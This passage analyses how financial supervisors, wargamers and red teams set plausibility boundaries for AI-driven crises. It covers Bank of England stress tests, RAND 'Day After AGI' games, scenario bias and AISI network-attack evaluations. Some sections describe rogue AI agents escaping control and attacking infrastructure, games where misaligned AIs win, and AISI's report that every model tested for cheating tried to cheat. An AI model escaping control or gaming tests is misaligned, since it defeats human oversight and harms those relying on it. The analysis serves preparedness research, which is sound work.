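The Bank said frontier AI "may move the bar" for severe but plausible scenarios because disruption could be faster, larger and more correlated, but it did not say how far. To reflect this, a planner could shorten the time between the publication of a flaw and the first attack, increase the number of firms affected on the same day, and assume that all of them need the same supplier's help. For example, a scenario in which one bank loses its payment system for two days might become one in which three banks lose theirs for five.

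The change also affects what counts as adequate preparation. The Bank asked whether some firms should be able to rebuild their systems from empty machines in an isolated environment, or have a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service in the meantime. Both are expensive, and a board would be very unlikely to approve either based on the old scenarios.

All three July scenarios describe a contest between attackers and defenders, so they leave out harm from AI that firms run themselves. Elsewhere in the July report, the Bank discussed AI agents that make payments or trade. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes the Bank's later warning that such agents could amplify market swings if many react to the same information. For now, trading firms use their more autonomous systems mainly for research, coding and surveillance. But the Bank also said in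 its November report that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. An agent could send thousands of mistaken payments without an attacker or an unpatched flaw, and a planner who treats the July scenarios as a complete list would miss that risk.

### What supervisors now test

According to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the voluntary test that began in April 2026 covers the disruption of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. The Bank will publish its findings in summer 2027, about 15 months after the test began, and AI models will probably be much more capable by then. Because the test starts from the outage, what a bank learns about operating without its cloud provider will still be useful, whether the cause was an AI attack or a fire.

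Earlier tests dealt with related problems. In 2022 the Bank asked firms to model corrupted data in a retail payments system. It found that they needed backup routes for the payments and ways to soften the effect on customers, such as extending credit. A 2024 test examined services that financial firms provide to one another and how an operational failure could damage confidence.

The 2027 test will include a frontier AI scenario. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the test will examine how individual firms and the wider sector respond to AI-related disruption and restore their services. The authorities also scheduled an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 percent of responding firms expected frontier AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high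 impact on their risks within two years. Managers are therefore unlikely to reject an AI scenario outright, but they may still argue about its size.

In January 2024, the ECB launched a cyber stress test of 109 banks (ECB, 2024). In its fictitious scenario, all preventive measures failed and an attack badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. The published description specifies this damage and doesn't depend on AI. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that the ECB had put 109 banks through a severe "AI-powered cyberattack scenario", but it was probably misdescribing the 2024 test. Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, may have been making the reasonable point that a test of recovery is also relevant to AI attacks, and the news report may have merged the two.

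The ECB's test is not evidence that euro area banks could cope with a capability jump. The ECB assumed that prevention had failed, so it didn't have to argue about how likely the attack was, much as in its reverse stress test. But a test of each bank's recovery doesn't show what happens if dozens of banks need the same outside specialists, or if attackers exploit a new flaw every week while the banks are still rebuilding.

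The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) is an economic exercise in which AI progress slows down instead of jumping. The 46 participants are banks, insurers, pension funds and other investors that finance companies outside the public stock and bond markets. They first report how they would respond to a five-year downturn. The Bank then tells them how the others said they would respond and lets them revise their answers. This can reveal, for example, that everyone planned to sell to the same buyers.

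The Bank of England's scenario begins with geopolitical conflict. Energy prices rise, computer hardware becomes scarce, and both slow the development of new AI models. UK output falls by 4 percent, the Bank's interest rate reaches 7 percent, and shares in British technology companies lose half their value. Software companies lose value partly because investors still expect AI to disrupt them later.

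That combination is possible because investors can believe both that AI will eventually destroy a software company's business and that this year's AI products will be late and expensive. The company then loses value, and no one gets the productivity gains that were supposed to offset the loss. The Bank set the overall severity by comparing the scenario with past crises and its own earlier tests, so the AI element makes the scenario more current but doesn't move the plausibility boundary much.

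The exercise therefore covers a setback for AI rather than a capability jump. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the Bank was considering turmoil caused by AI as one option for its next system-wide exercise but had not decided.

### Losses without an attack

A jump can also hurt banks and investors by lowering asset prices and borrowers' incomes. When new AI models pushed down software companies' shares early in 2026, investors began to doubt the companies' debt too. Software companies borrow heavily in the riskier credit markets, and the prices of their loans fell, as did shares in some funds that lend privately to companies.

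Investors in some US funds of this kind began asking for their money back. Such funds typically pay out no more than 5 percent of their value each quarter, because they can't sell their loans quickly. The cap protects the fund from a run, but it also gives investors a reason to request withdrawals before others do. The Bank said in July that the effect on British financial stability had been limited so far.

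This episode is an actual case of better AI leading to financial losses, and it took far fewer steps than a cyber scenario would. The losses required only that investors change their minds about the software companies' future profits, not that the companies lose customers first. A scenario in which a new model cuts the value of software loans within weeks is therefore well inside the plausibility boundary. A scenario in which the losses threaten large banks needs further assumptions about how much those banks have lent to the funds, and on what terms.

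Lending to AI companies would not offset a lender's losses on software companies in a downturn like the one in the private-markets exercise, where both groups lose value together. A lender might hold both kinds of loan because software companies suffer if AI does well and AI companies suffer if it does badly. There will be plenty of AI debt to hold, since the Bank estimates, according to Dow Jones, that the largest technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8 percent of all issuance by financially strong companies. The Bank has warned firms to check their assumptions about which assets move together, since covariances estimated in calm years are unreliable in a downturn.

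The effect on jobs is slower and much less certain. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. They asked for forecasts of the US economy, first without conditions and then assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The respondents knew that this described what AI could do, and that firms might take longer to use it.

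In the rapid case, the economists expected annual growth of 3.5 percent and a fall in the share of adults who work or look for work from 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. Across the expert groups, respondents attributed about half of that fall to AI, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. This is a large social change, but spread over a quarter of a century, it wouldn't bankrupt many lenders.

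How much a given number of job losses raises unemployment depends on how quickly they happen. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so 10 million is nearly 6 percent of it. If 10 million jobs disappeared in two years and the people who lost them kept looking for work, the unemployment rate would rise by almost 6 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.5 points in the Fed's severely adverse scenario for 2026. A planner can therefore build a severe scenario by taking a mainstream estimate of total job losses and shortening the time they take. Whether the scenario is plausible then depends on whether the losses could happen within two years.

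Most critics of fast-collapse stories focus on this step. The economists in the survey put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress at 61 percent, but they kept their main forecasts close to past trends because firms adopt new tools slowly, infrastructure may run short, and governments respond when jobs disappear. Karger and colleagues also describe the work of Daron Acemoglu, a more sceptical economist, who estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. He thinks most of the tasks that AI can affect are worth little or cannot yet be automated reliably.

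On the other side, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. The early evidence is inconclusive. One US study found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13 percent relative to others. A Danish study found similar declines among young workers, but the declines were not strongly linked to employers' adoption of AI, so something else may have caused them.

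Karger and colleagues found that the experts' disagreement came mainly from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less from different views of how fast AI would improve. A team designing a scenario would therefore do better to run one large capability jump with slow, medium and fast adoption than to spend months refining its forecast of the time horizon and then apply a single assumption about jobs.

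Federal Reserve officials have described wider ranges of outcomes. In a February 2025 speech, Michael Barr contrasted a future in which AI mostly helps people with existing work with one in which it transforms the economy. That June, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*, Mark Wynne and Lillian Derr of the Dallas Fed included two extreme outcomes, the end of scarcity and human extinction, and said there was little evidence for giving either much weight. A bank can leave extinction out of its stress test without settling how likely it is, because no amount of capital would help. That reason doesn't apply to governments and AI developers, since they may be able to reduce the risk.

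### A test from cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before going public, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, and that it also saw no immediate threat.

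The announcement came only five months after the Bank published its scenarios, so it is a fair test of them. The Bank had said that other "step change" moments might follow the one in cyber, so it had allowed for a surprise of this general kind. It had also discussed the risk that cryptography might be broken, but by quantum computers. It advised firms to list where they use encryption, start planning their move to the new standards, and be ready to speed up if the threat changed. A firm that followed this advice would be well prepared now, even though the threat came from a different source.

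The three scenarios fit the case poorly because they are about flaws in software. A supplier can fix an ordinary flaw with an update to one product. If a cryptographic algorithm is weak, every product that uses it may need replacing, and two banks that exchange encrypted messages have to make compatible changes, so installing updates faster wouldn't be enough. A bank also can't undo some of the harm, since an attacker who recorded its encrypted traffic years ago could read it once there is a practical way to break the algorithm.

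Access would matter here too, because if two companies found weaknesses independently, a third might do the same and might not tell a government first. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027, at most seven months after the announcement. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber is about as long, though it was measured on hacking tasks and may not apply to discoveries in mathematics. Most banks have older systems than AI companies and could hardly move so fast.

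Confidence fell before any damage occurred. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography for its security, nevertheless fell sharply in price. The July scenarios connect a loss of confidence to severe incidents that have already happened. A planner should add a case in which a credible announcement of a weakness comes before any attacker has used it, and banks have to reassure customers before they know which of their own systems are affected.

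## Wargames and what players will accept

No model can calculate what a finance minister would do in the hours after an announcement like the one about cryptography, but wargames and tabletop exercises can at least record what people playing the minister decide. The designers of these exercises also need a plausibility boundary, though they seldom put a number on it.

### How a game draws the line

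The designers first stipulate an event, such as a wave of cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controls. Experts then check whether a coherent series of events could lead to it from the present. The last test is whether the players take the event seriously enough during the game to make decisions about it. If they don't, they "fight the scenario", as wargamers put it, and spend the session arguing that it could never happen.

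A wargame's plausibility boundary depends on who is playing, whereas anyone with the same data can check whether a scenario falls within a given Mahalanobis distance. An attack that a security engineer finds routine may sound like science fiction to a treasury official, so the game's boundary is hard to defend to a bank that objects to the scenario. But a game can include events for which no data exist. A player who objects will usually name the step that is hard to believe, and the designer can fix it.

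Players' acceptance of a scenario is weaker evidence of plausibility than it looks, because facilitators ask them to go along with the premise and most do. A player may put the chance of the event at one in a thousand and still play it with conviction. Asking players outright how plausible they find the scenario is more informative. *Strategic Information Warfare*, from the American research organisation RAND, describes an exercise about information warfare in a conflict with Iran. RAND ran it six times between January and June 1995 and used the sessions partly to learn how plausible senior people from government and industry found such scenarios.

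### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND now applies the same method, "The Day After", to crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Rich Girven of RAND reported that in about a year the team ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page reports hundreds of simulations.

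*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format in detail. Ten to 16 people, who need no preparation, play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Experts brief the players, who ask questions, argue about objectives and recommend a response. In a second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the players then look back at their earlier choices. Some groups also "backcast", or work out what the country could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or limit the damage.

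Robot Insurgency opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the control systems of water and power plants. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. The agents, whose motives are unknown, are spreading worldwide and have started to take over factories.

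RAND uses the same two conditions to choose every scenario in the series, including Robot Insurgency, Viral Uplift and Cyber Surprise. Each scenario must be an acute crisis for US national or economic security and a signpost on the way to a future that AI has transformed. Neither condition concerns how likely the scenario is. Smith and colleagues say that experts often discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and loss of control together, since a rogue agent would at first have to act through computer systems. They admit that it is unclear how a loss of control would come about, but justify including it by the size of the possible harm.

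Taken alone, that justification would allow any scenario that was bad enough. RAND keeps its scenarios believable mainly by changing little else. The game is set only 12 to 18 months ahead, and players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today unless the briefing says otherwise. This makes the premise easier to accept, but it keeps defences fixed while the time horizon of AI models, at a four-month doubling time, grows by a factor of eight to 23. Fixed defences are a reasonable assumption for water pumps, which last for decades, but less so for a browser whose maker, like Mozilla, is using the same models to find and fix its flaws.

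*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, and states and other groups then race to acquire similar weapons. An accidental release is probably easier to believe than an attack, because the scenario doesn't have to explain why anyone would start a pandemic that could kill their own side.

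### What the players disputed

Once players in Robot Insurgency accepted the attack, they argued about who was behind it. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent a move against Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks within days. The US could hardly do both, so players in every session asked for a faster way to attribute attacks. In two sessions they also disagreed about the public's role. Some wanted citizens to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

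In Viral Uplift, players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on a wargame they ran six times. China launches a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and then an American company asks for government support, saying it has already reached AGI. Players had to judge whether either claim was credible before they could respond. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted to move so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

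Senior policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France ran into a similar difficulty in three exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional, state-backed model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight competitor with few safeguards appeared, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem. Participants had no agreed trigger for declaring a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They wanted governments to set such triggers in advance. This is one case where a game could lead to a numerical threshold, such as how many hospitals or banks have to be offline before ministers meet.

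### What the reports concluded about preparedness

All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted to shut down infected machines, and they thought the US government was poorly equipped to do it. They also wanted backup systems for essential services such as finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. One group pointed out that such an AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they planned to use to coordinate the response.

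Players also named measures they would take whoever was behind the attack, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Most of these would also help against a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang, so a government can justify them without knowing how likely a robot insurgency is. The same is true of the top priority in Viral Uplift, better biological surveillance and early warning, which would also help detect a natural outbreak.

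The lists are less useful for deciding how much to spend, because players could ask for a capability without giving up another. Smith and colleagues plan to rerun the scenario with some of these capabilities, such as rapid attribution, already in place to see whether they help. That would test the capabilities better than collecting another round of requests.

*Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together 26 further games about economic crises, business and civil society. Players in nearly all of them warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets. RAND had given these players a severe disruption, so their warning is better evidence of weak safety nets than of how fast jobs would disappear. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast that speed, and the economists expected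 much slower change.

### Letting the players or the dice decide

RAND's designers choose in advance what the AI can do, whereas in Intelligence Rising capabilities emerge from the rules and the players' choices. Teams play governments and AI companies racing towards what the game calls radically transformative AI, and they compete for researchers, data and computing power. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all.

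Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. Governments were slow and mostly reactive. Theft of models or secret algorithms was among the most common events, and races often ended with the losing side using force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. The designers did not script these endings, which makes them more interesting than a crisis that RAND writes into a briefing. But a pattern that recurs in 43 games may still come from the rules, since players will steal if the rules make theft easy. The evidence also consists of the recollections of three lead facilitators, who may remember dramatic games best. A planner who wants to rely on the theft result should make theft harder in a few games and see whether players still steal as often.

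Even after years of running games about rapid AI progress, the facilitators say they often still find it hard to accept what continued progress at that pace would mean. A new player's disbelief is therefore a poor reason to leave it out of a scenario.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed AI scenarios, also leaves the AI's goals to chance in its tabletop exercise. The AI's player draws them from a distribution that includes aligned goals (those the developers intended), misaligned goals, and mixtures of the two. One run assumed that a cautious and competent US government would lead an international agreement to pause AI, and the humans won easily. In another run, China was the cautious and competent government. With less computing power and influence to bargain with, it failed to get an agreement, and the AIs won easily.

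The two runs don't show that only the US can bring about a pause if the draw gave the AI different goals in each, because either the government or the AI's goals could explain the result. To find out which, the organisers would have to keep the AI's goals the same and change only the government. Random draws can also fail to produce a badly misaligned AI. If a fifth of draws produced one, five runs would have a 33 percent chance of containing none (0.8⁵). A government that wants to practise for that case has to specify it in advance, as RAND does.

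Games of this kind can still reveal causal links that no historical dataset contains. In the China run, missile strikes destroyed data centres. One month of Taiwan's chip production then made up a larger share of the world's remaining computing power, so Taiwan suddenly mattered more. A planner could use this link in a financial scenario even if they thought the war unlikely, because anything that made existing chips obsolete would have a similar effect.

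Planners should not count a game and a scenario based on it as separate pieces of evidence. Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) say that tabletop exercises informed their work on *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan for delaying superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. If players later find a game based on that plan convincing, they may only be agreeing with earlier players.

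Organisers can also use software as the opponent. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of two House committees played the US government. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. This probably keeps the opponent's moves realistic, but it has the weakness of any method that resamples history, because the agent learned from operations that had already been detected.

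### Canada's five futures

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, reports that about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers started from uncertainty about how fast capabilities grow, how well people can control AI, and how many developers are at the frontier.

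Combining five rates of progress, two degrees of control and three numbers of developers would already give 30 scenarios. The organisers instead picked five futures for 2030. In one, AI stalls near its current level. In another, AI is advanced but not AGI, and people mostly control it, but society becomes dangerously dependent on it. The other three involve superintelligence controlled by several rivals, by a single actor, or by nobody.

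Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose these futures because they reveal a range of largely neglected risks. The authors ask readers to set likelihood aside and consider "What if they occurred?" This is a sensible way to find gaps in a government's plans, but it means that the number of scenarios of each kind doesn't indicate probability. Superintelligence appears in three of the five scenarios, but a minister would be wrong to infer a 60 percent chance of it by 2030.

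The organisers included a stall in AI progress, which they thought unlikely, to mark the lower end of the range. Most AI exercises consider only rapid progress, so their players never find out which preparations would be wasted if progress stopped.

### Why detail makes a scenario convincing

Designers add places, dates and casualty figures so that players will believe in an event, but these details also make people overestimate how likely it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, called this error the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known experiment, they described a woman named Linda who was outspoken, had studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

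That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The last term is at most 1, so the two events together cannot be more probable than A alone. The students seem to have judged how well each description fitted Linda, and the extra detail improved the fit.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, and the analysts rated the two events together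 more than three times as likely as the suspension alone.

A path to something like Robot Insurgency might have five steps. AI agents become capable enough within 18 months, escape their developer's control, spread unnoticed, get into the control systems of vehicles and power plants, and confuse investigators for a week. Suppose an expert gives each step a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. The story sounds convincing at each step, but the probability of the whole path is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. For the whole path to have a 70 percent chance, each step would need about 93 percent.

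Adding a sixth step with a 90 percent chance, such as the attack killing people in a large city, would make the scenario more vivid but lower its probability to 15 percent. The designer may still be right to add it, because players need something specific to respond to. But nobody should then use the players' reactions to estimate how likely the attack is.

Critics have objected that some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist. Wording does matter. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65 percent of students made the error when they estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Only 25 percent made it when asked how many out of 100 men fit each description. A designer can therefore ask experts how many of 100 years like the next one they would expect to include each event.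 Asking about the event alone before anyone has heard the story also helps.

Acting out an event may distort judgement further. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning, and they then rated the outcome they had imagined as more likely. Wargame players spend two hours imagining the event. If their average estimate rises from 5 to 15 percent during a session with no new evidence, the planner should keep the first figure.

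Detailed scenarios can still be useful. A 17 percent chance of a deadly attack on infrastructure would be far above any sensible cut-off. Even if the path had a 1 percent chance, the same damage might happen in other ways, as the reverse stress test of a payments outage showed.

### What a game can prove

One session of a game is enough to reveal a flaw in a plan, such as relying on telephones that would be down. Showing how governments would typically behave takes many more sessions. If n independent groups all make the same choice, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the share of similar groups that would do the same is 0.05^(1/n). For the four Robot Insurgency sessions, that bound is 47 percent, so even a unanimous result would be compatible with about half of similar groups choosing differently.

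Smaller groups would help by producing more results from the same number of players. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, who uses wargames to study decisions under uncertainty, told The Record that players generally sit in groups of four to six. The 50 people who played Robot Insurgency could have been split into ten groups of five, and a unanimous result from ten groups would raise the lower limit to 74 percent. But a group of five can't represent all the departments that would argue in a real crisis.

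The choice of players also matters. Of those 50 people, 17 were current or former government officials, and the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND invited some of the officials because they had worked on AI or shown an interest in it. Those officials were probably more willing to accept an AI crisis as plausible than the average minister would be.

Scenarios can also gain credibility they haven't earned. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) criticises reports that AI companies are rehearsing for a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, that they expect within six to 12 months. Lawson argues that the news media treat such a scenario as evidence of the threat because serious people have taken the trouble to imagine it, and suspects that the companies want to influence Congress. A company's motives are a good reason to have someone without a stake in the outcome check its scenario's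 path, though they don't make the scenario false.

Lawson's best example is a RAND study from 1996, in which Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the US is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have been the least effective part of Iran's response so far. The designers chose a plausible enemy and war but overestimated the weapon. The players could not have discovered this by playing, because the designers had stipulated that the attacks would work.

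Other exercises seem to have predicted real events. Between January and August 2019, the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, in which travellers brought a new influenza virus home from China. In the scenario, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that October described confusion over who was in charge, too little money, and shortages of protective equipment and ventilators that American factories could not quickly relieve. Covid-19 reached the US in January 2020, and the same problems hampered the response.

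That doesn't show that exercises can predict disasters. If governments held 100 exercises, each about an event with a 3 percent chance of happening in the next two years, about three would look like predictions, and people would forget most of the others. RAND set Robot Insurgency in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack came. This would count against a forecast, but Girven says the series aims for preparedness rather than prediction, which would make each exercise a test of decisions and not of how likely the scenario is.

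The reply is fair but incomplete. A government with a limited budget still has to choose which crises to rehearse and which weaknesses to repair, and for that it needs an estimate of likelihood from outside the game. If the purpose is preparedness, an exercise that changes nothing has failed even when its scenario comes true. Crimson Contagion's organisers could argue that they had only about three months between the draft report and the first American case, but officials in Louisiana had longer. In July 2004 they and the federal emergency agency, FEMA, rehearsed for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and forced more than a million people to leave. A shortage of money delayed the follow-up workshops, and the plans were still unfinished when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months after the exercise.

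## Red teams and what their tests can show

A red team tries the attack, so it can supply evidence about a step that a wargame has to assume. In a wargame, the designers decide whether an attack works, and the players have to accept their decision.

Some red teams attack a system, such as a bank's network, and others attack the assumptions behind a plan. A team attacking a network counts a method as credible if real criminals or spies have used it, or if the team can make it work. Teams that attack a plan use a lower standard and will challenge an assumption if the plan depends on it and nobody can show why it has to be true.

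### How banks' red teams choose an attack

In a threat-led penetration test, hired specialists attack a bank's live systems using the methods of real attackers. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, so the bank also learns whether its security staff would notice an intruder. Britain's programme is CBEST, and the EU's is TIBER-EU. According to Regulation Tomorrow, the EU law DORA requires financial firms to go through such a test at least every three years.

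Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), an outside intelligence firm writes the scenarios. It first studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for things like leaked passwords and exposed software, and identifies the groups most likely to target the bank, their motives and their usual methods. It then writes a long list of attack scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three after hearing from the testers and the authority that oversees the test. The firm's final report must cover an attack that interrupts a service, one that corrupts data and one that exposes confidential information. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks trying to carry out the chosen attacks.

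The ECB wants the scenarios to focus on "what is realistic rather than theoretically possible". The European Union (2025) likewise describes the attackers to imitate, in its detailed rules for DORA, as those "perceived as posing a genuine cyber threat". Like a stress test based on past recessions, this standard is easy to defend but misses attack methods that nobody has used yet. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated, it would grow about 200-fold between two tests three years apart.

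The ECB leaves some room for unprecedented attacks by allowing one of the three scenarios to be a "scenario-X", which doesn't have to follow any known attacker. The ECB reasons that familiar methods may fail against a particular bank, and a real attacker would then improvise. A scenario-X is also an option if the intelligence firm expects methods nobody has seen yet, or thinks an attack matters greatly to the bank even though the threat intelligence doesn't point to it. If the bank doesn't pick a scenario-X at the start, the people running the test can agree to turn one of the other scenarios into one during the attack.

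A capability jump fits most naturally into scenario-X. But scenario-X is optional, and the ECB doesn't specify how likely the new method has to be. Its credibility depends on the intelligence firm's professional judgement. The bank can question that judgement more easily if the firm points to something a model has already done in a laboratory.

The ECB also lets the bank give testers a "leg-up", such as a working account or information about an internal system, because testers can't spend months preparing or break the law as real attackers may. A leg-up could also stand in for a better AI model. If a planner thinks next year's models will get into the network within days, the bank can give the testers that access on the first morning and see what happens. The bank then doesn't have to decide how likely the break-in is, but it learns nothing about whether its outer defences would hold. The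 ECB rules out leg-ups that hand over the target itself or switch off security controls.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* describes the British tests in similar terms, as mirroring "realistic adversarial behaviours". In July 2026 the Bank said it was adding AI scenarios to different forms of cyber and operational testing, and that this work would probably need to focus more on disruption at many firms at once. It did not name CBEST, but UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body, lists CBEST and a related programme, STAR-FS, among the tests for which the Bank is considering AI scenarios. The update to CBEST therefore seems to be in progress and separate from the frontier AI test planned for 2027.

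TIBER-EU already allows joint tests of several firms. If a technology supplier takes part, at least one scenario must cover the systems it runs for those firms.

### What simulated attacks can prove

AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers, to see how far AI models could get without human help. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over fully, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

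Since April 2026, a planner whose scenario has an AI model taking over a company network by itself has been able to cite an AISI result instead of relying on argument. But AISI concluded only that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 percent chance of alerting defenders, who would then shut the intruder out, even a model that never made a mistake would finish only 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). At 1 percent per step, it would finish 72 percent of the time.

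A bank can't use AISI's result to judge which of these figures is closer to the truth. A threat-led test can help because it measures how quickly the bank's own staff notice an intruder, but human intruders may set off alarms more or less often than an AI model would. AISI plans to build networks with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Until it has results from them, planners have to use judgement to combine the two kinds of evidence.

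A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned that this didn't show the model was unable to attack such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. In May, a newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). A plausibility boundary based on the April failure would have been out of date within about a month.

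Small numbers of test runs make this worse. If a model fails all ten test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10), at 95 percent confidence). If the true rate is 10 percent, there is about a one-in-three chance that all ten runs fail, but an attacker who tried 50 times would almost certainly succeed at least once. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, so 50 would cost around $4,250. On a defended network, the failed attempts might reveal the attacker.

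Token limits can also hide what a model can do, as in AISI's time-horizon tests. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon at 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. On AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

If a model fails to carry out an attack in testing, a planner can reasonably leave that attack out of next month's exercise, provided the testers spent as much as an attacker would and can explain what stopped the model. The failure is a poor reason to leave the attack out of a three-year testing cycle. Successful attacks need checking too, because every model that AISI tested for cheating tried to cheat, and a shortcut that works in a test may not exist in a real network.

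### Attacking the plan's assumptions

Intelligence analysts have standard methods for attacking a plan, and *A Tradecraft Primer*, a US government manual from 2009, describes two that suit capability jumps. In one, the key assumptions check, analysts write down their conclusion and list everything that must be true for it to hold. They then ask why they are confident about each item and what would change their minds. The manual's example is the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington, DC. Many people assumed that a lone gunman was driving a white van, but the killers were a man and a teenager in a blue car.

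High-impact, low-probability analysis starts with an event that most colleagues think unlikely. The analysts work out several ways it could happen and list early signs of each. The method resembles a reverse stress test, except that its main product is the list of signs, and neither method produces a probability.

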